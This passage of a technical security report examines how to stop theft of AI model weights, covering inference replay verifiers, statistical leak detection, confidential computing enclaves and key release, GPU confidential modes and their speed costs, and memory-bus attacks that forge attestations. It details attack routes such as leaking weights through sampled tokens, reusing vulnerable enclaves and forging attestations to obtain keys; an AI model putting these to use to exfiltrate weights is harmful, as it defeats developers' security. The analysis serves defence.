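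Companies have reasons to replay answers even if they aren't worried about theft. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault in Anthropic's service that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and went unnoticed for weeks. In their tests, 300 tokens were enough to tell almost perfectly whether a server had secretly switched to a 4-bit version of the model. The 2026 conference version of *DiFR* adds that a company that records its seeds can check any logged request later. Replay might also catch sabotage like that demonstrated by Eclypsium and NVIDIA, if the altered weights changed any of the sampled answers.

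The check works less well when the verifier and the server use different hardware. Token-DiFR's standard score could reliably detect a small change in sampling temperature on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, when the hardware matched, but not when one ran on an H200 and the other on an A100. A company that serves one model on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs would do best with a verifier on each type of hardware.

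### How much a thief could still send

Rinberg and colleagues calculated the most information that any attacker, however clever, could send without the verifier rejecting the output. If the verifier would accept *k* different tokens at some position, the server's choice among them can convey at most log₂ *k* bits, which is zero when only one token is acceptable. Averaging this limit over all positions gives the maximum number of bits the server can leak per token.

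The tests covered two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, and two Qwen mixture-of-experts models, the larger being Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 500 real chat prompts in up to 500 tokens each. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the verifier limited leaks to less than 0.5% of the information that the tokens could theoretically carry, which would slow a thief more than 200-fold. At 1,000 GB of output a day, stealing 1 TB of weights would take over 200 days instead of one.

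That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of replay. The one-day estimate assumes that the server can send arbitrary tokens, which would produce gibberish that is easy to spot without replay. The 188-day estimate in the previous section assumed that hidden data could fill a tenth of normal text, or about 3.2 bits per token. Replay limits the leak to half a percent of a token's theoretical maximum of roughly 16 bits, or 0.08 bits, which is about 40 times less. However, the 0.08 bits is a ceiling, and Rinberg and colleagues expect real attackers to leak far less.

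The abstract puts the false-positive rate below 0.01%, but this counts only honest tokens that the verifier labels "dangerous". The results behind the headline figure allow up to 0.5% of tokens to fall into a milder category, "suspicious". An appendix gives an example with a rate of 0.1% and under 1 bit per token left to the attacker, a much weaker limit than the headline one. The 100-replica site in the previous section generates about 6 billion tokens a day, so even at 0.01%, checking 1% of them could produce up to 6,000 false alarms daily.

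### Replay combined with compression and a cap

The 200 days also assume that the thief sends the weights uncompressed. At 1.15 bits per weight, the level at which Brown and colleagues found little loss of accuracy in a small model, a model stored at 8 bits per weight shrinks about sevenfold:

$$200\ \text{days}\times\frac{1.15}{8}\approx 29\ \text{days}.$$

Nobody has shown that a trillion-weight model still works after such compression. With milder compression, to 3 bits per weight, the theft would take 75 days.

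An egress limit multiplies these times. The last column uses the previous section's 24 GB daily cap for a 100-replica site sending plain text.

| Size of the stolen copy | 1,000 GB a day, no replay | 1,000 GB a day, with replay | 24 GB a day, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB (8 bits per weight) | 1 day | 200 days | 23 years |
| 376 GB (3 bits) | 9 hours | 75 days | 8.6 years |
| 144 GB (1.15 bits) | 3.5 hours | 29 days | 3.3 years |

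The two right-hand columns apply only to a thief who wants to stay unnoticed. A thief who doesn't mind being caught could ignore the verifier and send the smallest copy at full speed, which takes three and a half hours without a cap. Replay would help only if the alarm and the response both came within that time. With the cap, the same theft would take six days, which should be long enough for a security team to shut the server down. A company could instead hold every answer until the verifier had approved it. At the throughputs given above, that would take perhaps 20 to 33% more computing, and customers would wait longer.

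### Adding up weak evidence

An attacker who leaks weights slowly may leave too little evidence in any one answer to justify an alarm. But a verifier that checks answers indefinitely and flags every unusual one will eventually flag an honest server. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses both problems by combining evidence across answers.

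Their method works like a series of bets against the server's honesty. It first studies answers from a period when the server is known to be clean, and finds an upper limit *q* on how often an honest answer contains a mismatch of a given size. The evidence *M* starts at 1, and each new answer multiplies it:

$$M_{\text{new}}=M_{\text{old}}\times\big(1+\lambda(A-q)\big).$$

*A* is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and *λ* is the size of the bet, which is set using only earlier answers. If *q* is 10% and the bet is the largest allowed, a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5 and a clean answer halves it. The full method averages seven bets, each for a different size of mismatch.

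The alarm goes off when the average reaches 200. A gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair or losing games has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200, however long the game lasts. Likewise, an honest server has at most a 0.5% chance of ever setting off the alarm. Allowing another 0.5% for errors in measuring the honest rates raises the bound to 1%. Without such a bound, a security team would have to accept repeated false alarms or set the threshold arbitrarily.

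The researchers simulated leaks in an easier setting, where the compromised software doesn't know the seed, and a harder one, where it does. The easier setting requires keeping the random numbers in a separate, protected component. The researchers tested each model on 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers.

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Median answers before an alarm, easier setting | Streams caught at the highest leak rate tested, harder setting |
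|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B (mixture of experts) | 1.75% | 10 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 1.65% | 14 | 0% |

The method flagged every leaking stream in the easier setting and no honest streams in either setting. However, the 1,000 streams are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the researchers drew them all from the same 250 answers per model.

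The weak results in the last two rows are the most worrying because those models use a mixture of experts, as many of the largest models do. Honest replays of these two models differ more often, so a leak is harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suspect that small rounding errors sometimes change which experts a token uses, but they caution that testing four models isn't enough to establish the cause. The undetected leaks were at least slow. At 0.03 bits per token, the 100-replica site would lose about 23 MB a day, so even the 144 GB copy would take 17 years to leak.

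Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the earlier token-by-token rule from Rinberg's group, with an alarm at the first dangerous token. It flagged between 98% and 100% of the honest streams and missed every leak in the easier setting. The missed leaks are a more serious problem for the rule than the false alarms, which aren't surprising. The honest test for Qwen3-30B-A3B contained about 70,000 tokens, so flagging just 0.01% of them would produce seven alarms. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine alarms over time, so their rule wasn't designed for use in this form.

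The new method's 1% guarantee holds only while the service resembles the clean period. A different mix of prompts, a new chip or a software update may require new measurements. Repeating them could become a burden for a fleet that changes its serving engine every few weeks, and someone has to be sure each time that the server is still clean.

### Making replays exact

If honest replays matched perfectly, a single mismatched token would prove that something had gone wrong. One way to make them match is to force the accelerator to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) cites a throughput loss of about 20% for one such system, though DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own.

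Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that most operators don't need to change how the server computes. The rounding errors look random, but the chip, the software, the way the model is divided among chips, and the batch size almost always determine them. When all of these were fixed, ordinary serving engines gave results that were identical down to the last bit. The exception was certain code for compressed models, in which parallel parts of the chip add their results in whatever order they finish. The operator would only have to record the batch size of each pass as extra information for the verifier to reproduce the computation.

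The verifier may not need the same chips as the server. Cankaya used ordinary processors to reproduce a 4-billion-weight model's calculations as run on several Nvidia GPUs, and Badash and colleagues did the same for large matrix multiplications. Reproducing a flagship model's calculations this way would probably be very slow, but it might be practical for checking a few disputed answers. Both projects covered only Nvidia hardware, so Trainium and TPUs would need similar work.

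### What replay cannot cover

Replay checks only the answers that pass through the log. An intruder could also send weights out through an administrator's connection, a backup system or a developer's machine, and Rinberg and colleagues list all three as needing separate defences. They recommend that nothing leave a serving machine without a matching customer request. The log must record what was really sent, so a device outside the server's control should write it. Replay also doesn't detect distillation, because the answers used to train the copy are the model's real outputs.

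The method also can't protect small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key is about 30 billion times smaller than a 1 TB model, so slowing a leak 200-fold hardly protects the key. An accomplice who already has an encrypted copy of the weights from a backup needs only that key. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent such thefts.

The verifier holds a complete, readable copy of the weights, and an intruder who controls it can steal that copy and approve false answers. The verifier is easier to protect than a serving machine because it can work slowly, run simple code and send out little more than a verdict on each answer. Rinberg and colleagues suggest giving it to a separate team or running several independent verifiers. If the same administrators manage the servers and the verifier, one stolen login could compromise both.

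## Can confidential computing hide the weights from the machine's operator?

Confidential computing is meant to stop the operator, or anyone who has taken over the operator's machines, from reading the weights, whereas egress limits and replay defend against an intruder who can already read them. The model runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), and a key management service (KMS) gives the decryption key only to a TEE that is running approved code. NVIDIA's recent accelerators support this, often reducing throughput by a few percent. Confidential computing can keep a cloud company's administrators from reading the weights with their normal tools, if the developer also keeps the key from them.

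### From encrypted file to running model

In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer encrypts the weights before they reach the serving machine. A program on the host starts the TEE, also called an enclave. The enclave has no network connection of its own, only a narrow channel to the host, through which it receives the encrypted weights. It then obtains the key to decrypt them.

1. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The private key never leaves its memory.
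2. The hardware computes a hash of the enclave's code, called its measurement, and signs a document containing the measurement *m* and the public key *p*.
3. The enclave sends this attestation document to the KMS.
4. The KMS checks the signature and looks for *m* on its list of approved programs.
5. If both checks succeed, the KMS encrypts the weights' key *k* with *p* and returns the result, Enc*ₚ*(*k*).
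6. The enclave uses its private key to recover *k*, then decrypts the weights and starts serving.

The host carries all these messages, so the design has to work even if the host is hostile. A host that copies the reply in step 5 can't decrypt it without the private key. If it substitutes its own public key for *p*, the signature no longer matches. If it starts a modified enclave that writes the weights to disk, the measurement changes and the KMS doesn't release the key.

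The enclave program is a general loader that could run many different models. It contains no secrets, so anyone may inspect it. It receives the secret data after attestation.

### Three places to keep the key

The most convenient choice is the cloud company's own KMS, which often has built-in support for checking enclaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how this can fail. Suppose an attacker takes over the developer's administrator account at Amazon and finds the encrypted weights in storage and the matching key in Amazon's KMS. The key's policy allows only the approved enclave to use it, but an administrator can edit the policy. The attacker adds their own account to the policy and decrypts the weights on any machine, without attacking the enclave.

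The cloud company could do the same, because it runs the KMS and enforces the policy in software. A developer who keeps the key there still has to trust the operator, which is what confidential computing was supposed to avoid.

A developer can instead run a KMS on its own machine, perhaps in a different cloud, so that the host's operator can't edit its policy. But the developer then has to build a secure KMS, connect it to the enclaves over an outside network, and write code that checks attestation documents correctly. A mistake in that code could release the key to a fake enclave.

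In the third arrangement, the KMS runs inside the TEE, which generates the key and never releases it. RAND's top two security levels, SL4 and SL5, effectively require this. This arrangement is the hardest to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage. One workaround is to keep an enclave running permanently, with the key in its encrypted memory. If a power failure stopped every enclave that had the key, the developer would need another copy of the weights, stored and protected elsewhere.

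Wherever the KMS is, the developer can log each decryption and disconnect the KMS when no replica needs to load the weights. Disconnecting it is practical for a dangerous model with a handful of replicas, but a fleet that starts replicas all day would need the KMS connected most of the time.

### Including the accelerator

A TEE on the host's processor isn't enough to hide the weights, because they are in the accelerator's memory nearly all the time. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to extend the protection to the accelerator.

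Some accelerators have their own TEE. In the simpler version, only the accelerator can obtain the key to the weights, and the host passes along the encrypted weights without being able to read them. In the other version, the host's processor also has a TEE, which decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with a key it shares with the accelerator, and sends them across.

If the accelerator has no confidential computing features, the designer can attach it to the processor's TEE. Either the hardware lets only the TEE use the connection to the accelerator, or the whole virtual machine becomes the TEE and includes the accelerator. In both cases, the weights cross the connection unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach isn't fully secure. The second option also brings the virtual machine's operating system, and any flaws it has, inside the TEE.

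NVIDIA's design uses one trusted execution environment (TEE) on the processor and another on the accelerator. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that NVIDIA's accelerators work in confidential mode only alongside a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. NVIDIA publishes few details, so the researchers, from IBM and Ohio State University, worked out much of the design by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and an H100.

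At start-up, the driver in the virtual machine and the accelerator agree on session keys. Neither can read the other's private memory, so they exchange encrypted data through a buffer in ordinary memory. The sender encrypts the data and the receiver decrypts it. Within the accelerator, the weights are stored in plaintext in a protected region, and a firewall blocks the host's access. Gu and colleagues tested part of the firewall by trying to read all 4.2 million addresses through which a host normally controls the chip. With confidential mode on, 1,042 still returned a value. The researchers couldn't tell what most of these did and asked NVIDIA to explain them.

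Sources disagree about whether NVIDIA's Blackwell chips encrypt their own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says they do. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, write that a firewall protects the memory but nothing encrypts it. They ran 96,000 consecutive matrix multiplications on a B300, a Blackwell chip, and confidential mode slowed them by only 0.1%. The small slowdown is consistent with unencrypted memory but doesn't prove it, because dedicated circuits could encrypt memory with little delay. The analysis they cite doesn't settle the question either, because it covers the older H100. Memory encryption matters mainly against an attacker who can physically reach the memory.

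### What current chips support

A large model needs several accelerators, so the links between them need protection too. The older H100 can run alone in a confidential virtual machine, or several can run together in a mode called Protected PCIe, which encrypts traffic between the processor and the accelerators but not the NVLink traffic among the accelerators. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted for speed. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential containers list both modes for the H100 and the single-chip mode for the H200.

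Blackwell adds encrypted NVLink for up to eight accelerators, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Some features came later than the chips. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* show that an earlier driver fully supported a single B200 but could not yet replace its session keys during operation.

| Accelerator | Confidential mode | Links between accelerators |
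|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 and H200 | One chip, or a group in Protected PCIe mode | Unencrypted |
| NVIDIA B200 and B300 | One to eight chips | Encrypted NVLink |
| Google TPU | Unclear for outside developers | Unclear |
| Amazon Trainium | Unclear; perhaps through the virtual machine | Unclear |
| Huawei Ascend 910A | Research prototype, one chip | Not supported |

Eight B300s have about 2,300 GB of memory, so the trillion-weight model from earlier sections fits in one protected server. Yin and Wang confirmed that two B300s could exchange data at 510 GB per second inside a confidential virtual machine. They also found that a customer can't yet verify Fabric Manager, the host software that sets up the switches between accelerators, or check the routes it has programmed. Encryption should limit what a misrouted message reveals, but the customer still depends on the operator to configure the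 switches properly.

Deployments that spread a model across many servers are harder to protect. In 2025, confidential cloud machines didn't support the direct memory access that fast networks use. *Confidential LLM Inference* cites a limit of 3 GB per second between these machines, compared with 40 GB per second for ordinary ones. That limit would badly slow the separate prefill and decode pools that many operators use, and would probably make expert parallelism across hundreds of chips impractical.

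The unclear rows in the table matter a great deal for Claude, because Anthropic relies heavily on Trainium chips and TPUs. Amazon's Nitro System, which isolates virtual machines on its cloud, may offer a partial answer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that Amazon designed Nitro to give its own operators no access, that Amazon promises this in its service terms, and that an outside security firm examined the claim. This is good protection against a single dishonest technician. But Amazon both runs the machines and supplies the system that signs the attestations, so Nitro protects a developer from Amazon as a company less well than a chip whose attestations NVIDIA, Intel or AMD vouches for.

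### How much speed it costs

NVIDIA advertises confidential inference at 98% of normal performance, though the text of its post says "up to 98%". The post reports NVIDIA's tests of a Qwen model with 397 billion weights on B300s, using 14 combinations of prompt length and number of users. Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, with an average of 3.9%, and by more than 2% in 12 of the 14 tests.

Other researchers' results range much more widely. The table gives each loss as a share of normal throughput.

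| Measured by | Accelerator | Model and set-up | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 | 397 billion weights, tuned | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | 229 billion weights, tuned | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | 229 billion weights, tuned | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Standard software settings | 30–40% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | 27 billion weights, default settings | 21% |
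| Yin and Wang | One B300 | 27 billion weights, one setting changed | 9% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | 35 billion weights, mixture of experts, one setting changed | 19% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 7 billion weights | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 30 billion weights, mixture of experts | 17% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100 | 7 billion weights | 4.4–7.5% |

Confidential mode hardly slows the arithmetic. The delays arise when the processor and the accelerator communicate. Asad and Grunseid (2026) show this in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* with a small test program that imitates a model needing 181 commands per decoding step. Confidential mode added about 12 microseconds to each command the processor sent. The time per step rose from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they recorded the commands in advance and sent them as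 a single unit, it rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

Yin and Wang traced much of the loss they measured to a default setting in the serving engine vLLM. To save time, the engine prepares the next step while it is still copying out the results of the last one. In confidential mode the copies have to go one at a time, so trying to overlap the work wastes time, and turning the overlap off made the confidential server faster. They say this reduced the loss to about 1%, but they were comparing it with an ordinary server that also had the overlap turned off. Compared with the fastest ordinary server, the loss was still 9%. A further software change reduced it to about 8% with 512 requests at once, though they couldn't repeat that test on the B300.

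Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured the performance a customer might get from a confidential machine in Google's cloud. The drops from normal speed were 15% and 17%. Their headline figures, 17.7% and 21.1%, are higher because they express the loss as a share of the slower, confidential speed. Users also waited 22 to 28% longer for the first token. The researchers work for Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym and seem to have less at stake than Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai or Yin and Wang of Phala, since both of those companies work in confidential computing.

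Larger batches and longer prompts usually reduce the slowdown, which favours busy commercial services. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same effect on the H200. However, Yin and Wang found that faster accelerators lose a larger share of their speed, because the communication delays stay about the same while everything else gets quicker. The same software lost about 10% on a cheaper Blackwell card and about 26% on the B300 in one test. Newer chips could therefore lose more unless the software improves.

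For the fleet of 37,000 hosts estimated earlier, a 4% loss would require about 1,500 extra hosts, and a 21% loss nearly 10,000. A large developer can afford engineers to do the tuning, so the lower figure is more realistic, at least on NVIDIA hardware. The engineers would also have to speed up loading. In Yin and Wang's tests, vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load a model of about 60 GB in confidential mode, while their own loader took 8.4 seconds.

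### What the developer still has to trust

Attestation shows which program is running, but a program with a flaw still produces a valid measurement. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists vulnerable inference code among the things its design doesn't protect against, along with a compromised key-release administrator, side channels and physical attacks.

The serving engine has to run inside the TEE because it works with the weights. If a customer could exploit a flaw like those found in Triton and other engines, the customer's code would also run inside the TEE, where it could reach the plaintext weights, so confidential computing doesn't protect the weights from customers as it does from the operator. It may also make a leak harder to notice. If answers leave the TEE encrypted so that only the customer can read them, the operator can't check them for hidden data, and any replay has to happen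 inside another TEE.

Someone therefore has to check the code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that everyone whose secrets the enclave handles be able to read its source. The finished program could still differ from the source, perhaps because an intruder has got into the machine that compiles it. With a reproducible build, two parties can compile the same source separately and get identical files, so any difference reveals tampering. Every step has to be reproducible, including packaging the container and the enclave. If that isn't possible, analysts can use special tools to compare the finished program with its source, which is slower and less certain.

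The paper suggests that a well-designed enclave program might need few changes. This seems optimistic for a commercial service, given how often operators update their serving engines.

Old versions of an enclave program are also a danger. After the developer replaces a version that has a serious flaw, the host's operator may still have a copy. If the old version's measurement is still on the approved list, an attacker can start it, let it obtain the key with a genuine hardware signature, and then use the known flaw to extract the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

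The remedy is to remove the old measurement promptly, but a large fleet can't switch all at once. In the earlier example, a patch took 37.5 hours to reach every host. During such a rollout, the KMS has to accept both the old and new measurements, or hosts still waiting for the update can't restart. Removing the old measurement also doesn't stop replicas that already have the key, because attestation, as NVIDIA describes it, is typically a one-time event at start-up. The developer has to shut those replicas down as well.

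Confidential mode closes the crash-dump and debugging routes described earlier, since a TEE disables the tools that read a program's memory. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiling tool turns off its detailed tracing in this mode. Engineers investigating a slow or failing replica then have much less information, and they may be tempted to allow a debug version of the enclave. If the KMS released the key to that version, the operator could probably read the weights.

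NVIDIA's hardware and closed software remain part of the trusted computing base. Gu and colleagues examined six kinds of traffic between the processor and an H100. The contents of commands were encrypted, but some of the information around them was readable, and a hostile host might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands by changing that information. None of this gave the researchers access to weights, but weights travel through NVIDIA's closed CUDA software, and that was the only kind of traffic whose protection they couldn't assess. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

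### Products that protect prompts and products that protect weights

The same hardware can protect a customer's prompts, a developer's weights, or both, depending on who checks the attestation. The customer's software can check it before sending prompts, and the developer's KMS can check it before releasing the key to the weights. Many products sold as "confidential AI" mainly protect prompts.

Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted, mentioned earlier, is one of these. It is meant to hide prompts and answers from the cloud company and from Cohere. Intel runs the attestation service, and the customer's software checks the result. Cohere lets outsiders inspect the code inside the TEE and builds it reproducibly, though some firmware from the hardware makers and the cloud platform is closed. The same TEE might well make Cohere's weights harder to steal, but Cohere promises nothing about them in its description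 of the service's security.

In NVIDIA's reference design for proprietary models, the customer runs the model on machines it controls but can't read the weights, and the developer doesn't see the prompts or answers. Banks and hospitals may like that privacy, but it also means the developer can't watch for misuse or distillation as it can on its own service.

The design comes in two forms. The first uses an ordinary confidential virtual machine. For the second, NVIDIA adapts the design to Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers, and gives each group of containers its own small confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* pair the first form with products from the security company Fortanix, which check attestations and release keys, and note that other companies' key managers could do the same job.

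OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company that concentrates on the weights, released the Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026. It is an open standard for stating the conditions under which a model's key may be released. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique said that it "protects the model from the customer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The protected program first asks a key broker for a single-use challenge. The attestation must include that challenge, so no one can reuse an old attestation. The broker also checks whether the certificates behind the attestation have been revoked.

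The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestations and a placeholder key, so it doesn't test any of this on real hardware. The 91 public test cases also use made-up certificates and skip the accelerator's signature, so they check only that the software follows its own rules. OPAQUE says it separately ran the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two clouds. A developer would want to repeat that test on its own machines before sending anyone a valuable model.

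| System | Hides prompts from | Hides weights from | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Cohere and the cloud company | No promise | A described service, with code open to inspection |
| NVIDIA's reference design | The model's developer and the machines' operator | The customer and the machines' operator | A validated design |
| Weight Custody Manifest | Not its main purpose | The customer and the machines' operator | Public tests use synthetic evidence; OPAQUE reports its own hardware runs |

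The joint paper by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic proposes a design and does not describe how Claude runs. Irregular presents it as research that adds detail to RAND's brief advice to use confidential computing for the most dangerous models.

### Removing the host processor from the trusted base

NVIDIA's approach requires the developer to trust the Intel or AMD processor and the operating system inside the confidential virtual machine. Researchers at Huawei's laboratory in Zurich have tried to remove both requirements, so that the developer has to trust only the accelerator. They introduced the idea in *Ascend-CC* (2024). In *GUARDAIN*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues describe a later version, GuardAIn, which they built by changing the firmware and software of Huawei's Ascend 910A.

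The developer and the customer each check the accelerator's attestation, then agree on a key directly with it. The untrusted host copies the encrypted model and prompt into the accelerator's memory. Before decrypting anything, the accelerator removes the host's access to that memory and waits for confirmation. After the computation, it encrypts the answer and only then lets the host read that part of memory again.

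The host also supplies the list of operations to perform, and a hostile host could add an instruction to copy the weights out. To prevent this, the accelerator compares the list with a signed version before it starts. This check is the main addition a host-free design needs, because in NVIDIA's design, software in the confidential virtual machine does the equivalent job.

In tests, GuardAIn added less than 0.1% to the response time of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. The overhead reached 16% for a tiny model with short prompts, because the fixed time for encryption was large relative to the model's computation time. Loading also took longer because the chip had to decrypt and check the whole model, but this happens only once per start.

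The prototype is far from commercial serving. It handles one customer at a time, and Dhar and colleagues used a batch size of one in their Llama tests, so it gives up most of the savings from batching. They impose the one-customer limit to stop a dishonest model owner from passing one customer's data to another. A developer that only wants to protect its weights might be able to relax it.

The prototype's limit to a single chip is more serious. The 910A has 32 GB of memory, too little for most large models, and splitting a model across chips would require encrypting everything they exchange. The connection between chips carries 60 GB per second, while the prototype's encryption reached at most 6.1 GB per second. Dhar and colleagues conclude that a multi-chip version would need dedicated encryption hardware.

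## Does confidential computing withstand physical access to the machine?

A cloud company that can't read a protected server's memory through software still has physical access to the server, because it controls the building and its technicians do the repairs. Since 2025, researchers have shown that cheap devices attached to a server's memory can defeat the processor's trusted execution environment (TEE). The researchers didn't use these devices to steal a large language model's weights, but several of the attacks let them forge attestations. An attacker could use a forged attestation to get the key to the weights from a developer's key management service (KMS).

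### Four attacks on the memory bus

A server's processor stores most of its data on memory modules, small circuit boards that plug into slots. In a TEE, the processor encrypts the data before sending it to the modules. All four attacks use an interposer, a device that sits between a module and its slot and can record or interfere with the traffic. The attacker also needs control of the host's software, which a cloud company already has.

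| Attack | Memory type | TEEs affected | Cost of equipment | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Intel SGX | About $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys on AMD |
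| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 | On TDX, another virtual machine's memory and forged attestations |

SGX protects part of a single program, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. NVIDIA's confidential mode depends on such a virtual machine.

The first two attacks work only on servers with the older DDR4 memory. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, notes that Intel and AMD fixed the same team's 2024 attack, BadRAM, in software, but the underlying hardware remained exposed. TEE.fail extended the threat to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and its Xeon 6 line as the affected platforms.

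In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) tapped a memory bus for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, compared with an earlier estimate they cite of about $170,000 for the equipment. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, and signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newer processors. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software, but it doesn't hide the traffic from someone tapping the bus.

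In *DDRop* (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues describe a device that drops chosen memory writes, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. On TDX, they read another virtual machine's memory and left that machine running with its attestation status unchanged. They also gave a rogue virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one. Earlier DDR5 devices had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. The new device runs at full speed, and a person can install it in minutes.

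TDX has an optional, stronger integrity mode. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers read the other machine's memory only in the default mode. But the stronger mode doesn't prevent the forged measurement, so it wouldn't stop a KMS from releasing a key to the rogue machine.

### Why repeated ciphertext gives data away

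In these TEEs, the encrypted data *C* depends on the secret key *k*, the memory address *a* and the original data *P*:

$$C=E_k(a,P).$$

If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the memory module receives the same ciphertext twice. An observer can't decrypt it but can see that the value has repeated. When only a few values are possible, the observer may work out which ciphertext stands for which value. A program that signs documents handles a small set of values in an order that depends on its key, and Chuang and colleagues recovered keys from the pattern of repeated ciphertexts.

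Weights are much harder to read this way. The encryption works on blocks of 16 bytes, so a block holds eight 16-bit weights and has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to list. Intel describes TEE.fail as an attack on "low entropy data", meaning data with few likely values. Patterns in the ciphertext may still reveal something about a model. A timeline of TEE attacks on the blog Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, a 2024 method that extracted model weights through ciphertext. Its target networks were probably far smaller than a flagship language model.

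A stronger scheme would add a number *n* that changes with every write:

$$C=E_k(a,n,P).$$

Repeated data would then look different each time. If the processor could also check that *n* was the latest number, it would reject old data, and attacks like DDRop would fail. Security engineers call this guarantee freshness.

Intel's version of SGX for personal computers varied its encryption with every write, but it supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory. Intel gave up this protection on servers so that it could encrypt up to 1 TB. If the encryption were varied using an eight-byte counter for every 64-byte block, the counters would take up about 125 GB of a 1 TB memory, and the processor would need additional data and more memory reads to check that nobody had rolled them back.

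### What a forged attestation could obtain

In the loading process described in the previous section, the KMS releases the key that decrypts the weights to any machine with a genuine hardware signature and an approved measurement. A thief with a stolen attestation key can forge an attestation document that has both. The KMS would then release the decryption key to a machine with no protection. The thief would also need the encrypted weights file, which the host's operator already has.

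The thief doesn't have to tap a machine that serves the model. If the KMS accepts any genuine Intel server, the thief can buy one and attack it at leisure, so guards at the developer's sites wouldn't help. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) bases its threat model on this attacker, who owns a genuine machine and passes it off as one in a secure data centre.

TEE.fail also undermined NVIDIA's attestation. Chuang and colleagues ran work without any TEE while presenting a genuine attestation from another computer's accelerator as their own. This worked because nothing reliably tied the accelerator to the machine presenting its attestation. They did not extract a key from an NVIDIA chip. They tested the attack on dstack, a software kit from Phala, the company where Yin and Wang work.

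This weakness matters for served weights because in NVIDIA's design the confidential virtual machine handles the plaintext weights before sending them to the accelerator. A system like GuardAIn should resist a forged processor attestation, because only a genuine accelerator can use the key to decrypt the weights.

Chuang and colleagues also broke into Secret, a blockchain network in which every machine's TEE held the same master key, so attacking one machine could give them the key for the whole network. A serving fleet that uses a single key for every copy of the weights would have the same problem. Giving each site a separately encrypted file would at least help the developer identify which site had leaked and replace that site's key without changing the others.

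### Memory inside the accelerator's package

Once loaded, the weights are nearly always in the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory, which none of the four attacks involved. This memory sits beside the processor inside a sealed package, whereas an ordinary memory module plugs into a slot that a technician can reach by hand. Each stack of high-bandwidth memory has more than a thousand data connections, which are too small to reach without opening the package.

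The H100 doesn't encrypt this memory, and Blackwell chips may not either, so physical construction provides most of the protection against a tap. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a set of technical notes, excludes opening the package and probing its memory from the threat model because this is physically destructive. The memory also loses its contents without power, so the attacker would have to keep the chip running during the work. With the trillion-weight model on eight chips, one successful probe would yield at most an eighth of the weights. A well-funded state laboratory might manage such a probe, but a technician with a few minutes in a server room almost certainly couldn't.

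The host's memory is therefore the easier target. Weights pass through it during loading, and the caches that speed up new replicas would keep all or much of the model on modules that interposers can reach. An operator worried about physical attacks could clear the weights from host memory after loading and accept slower starts, or cache only files that the accelerator itself decrypts.

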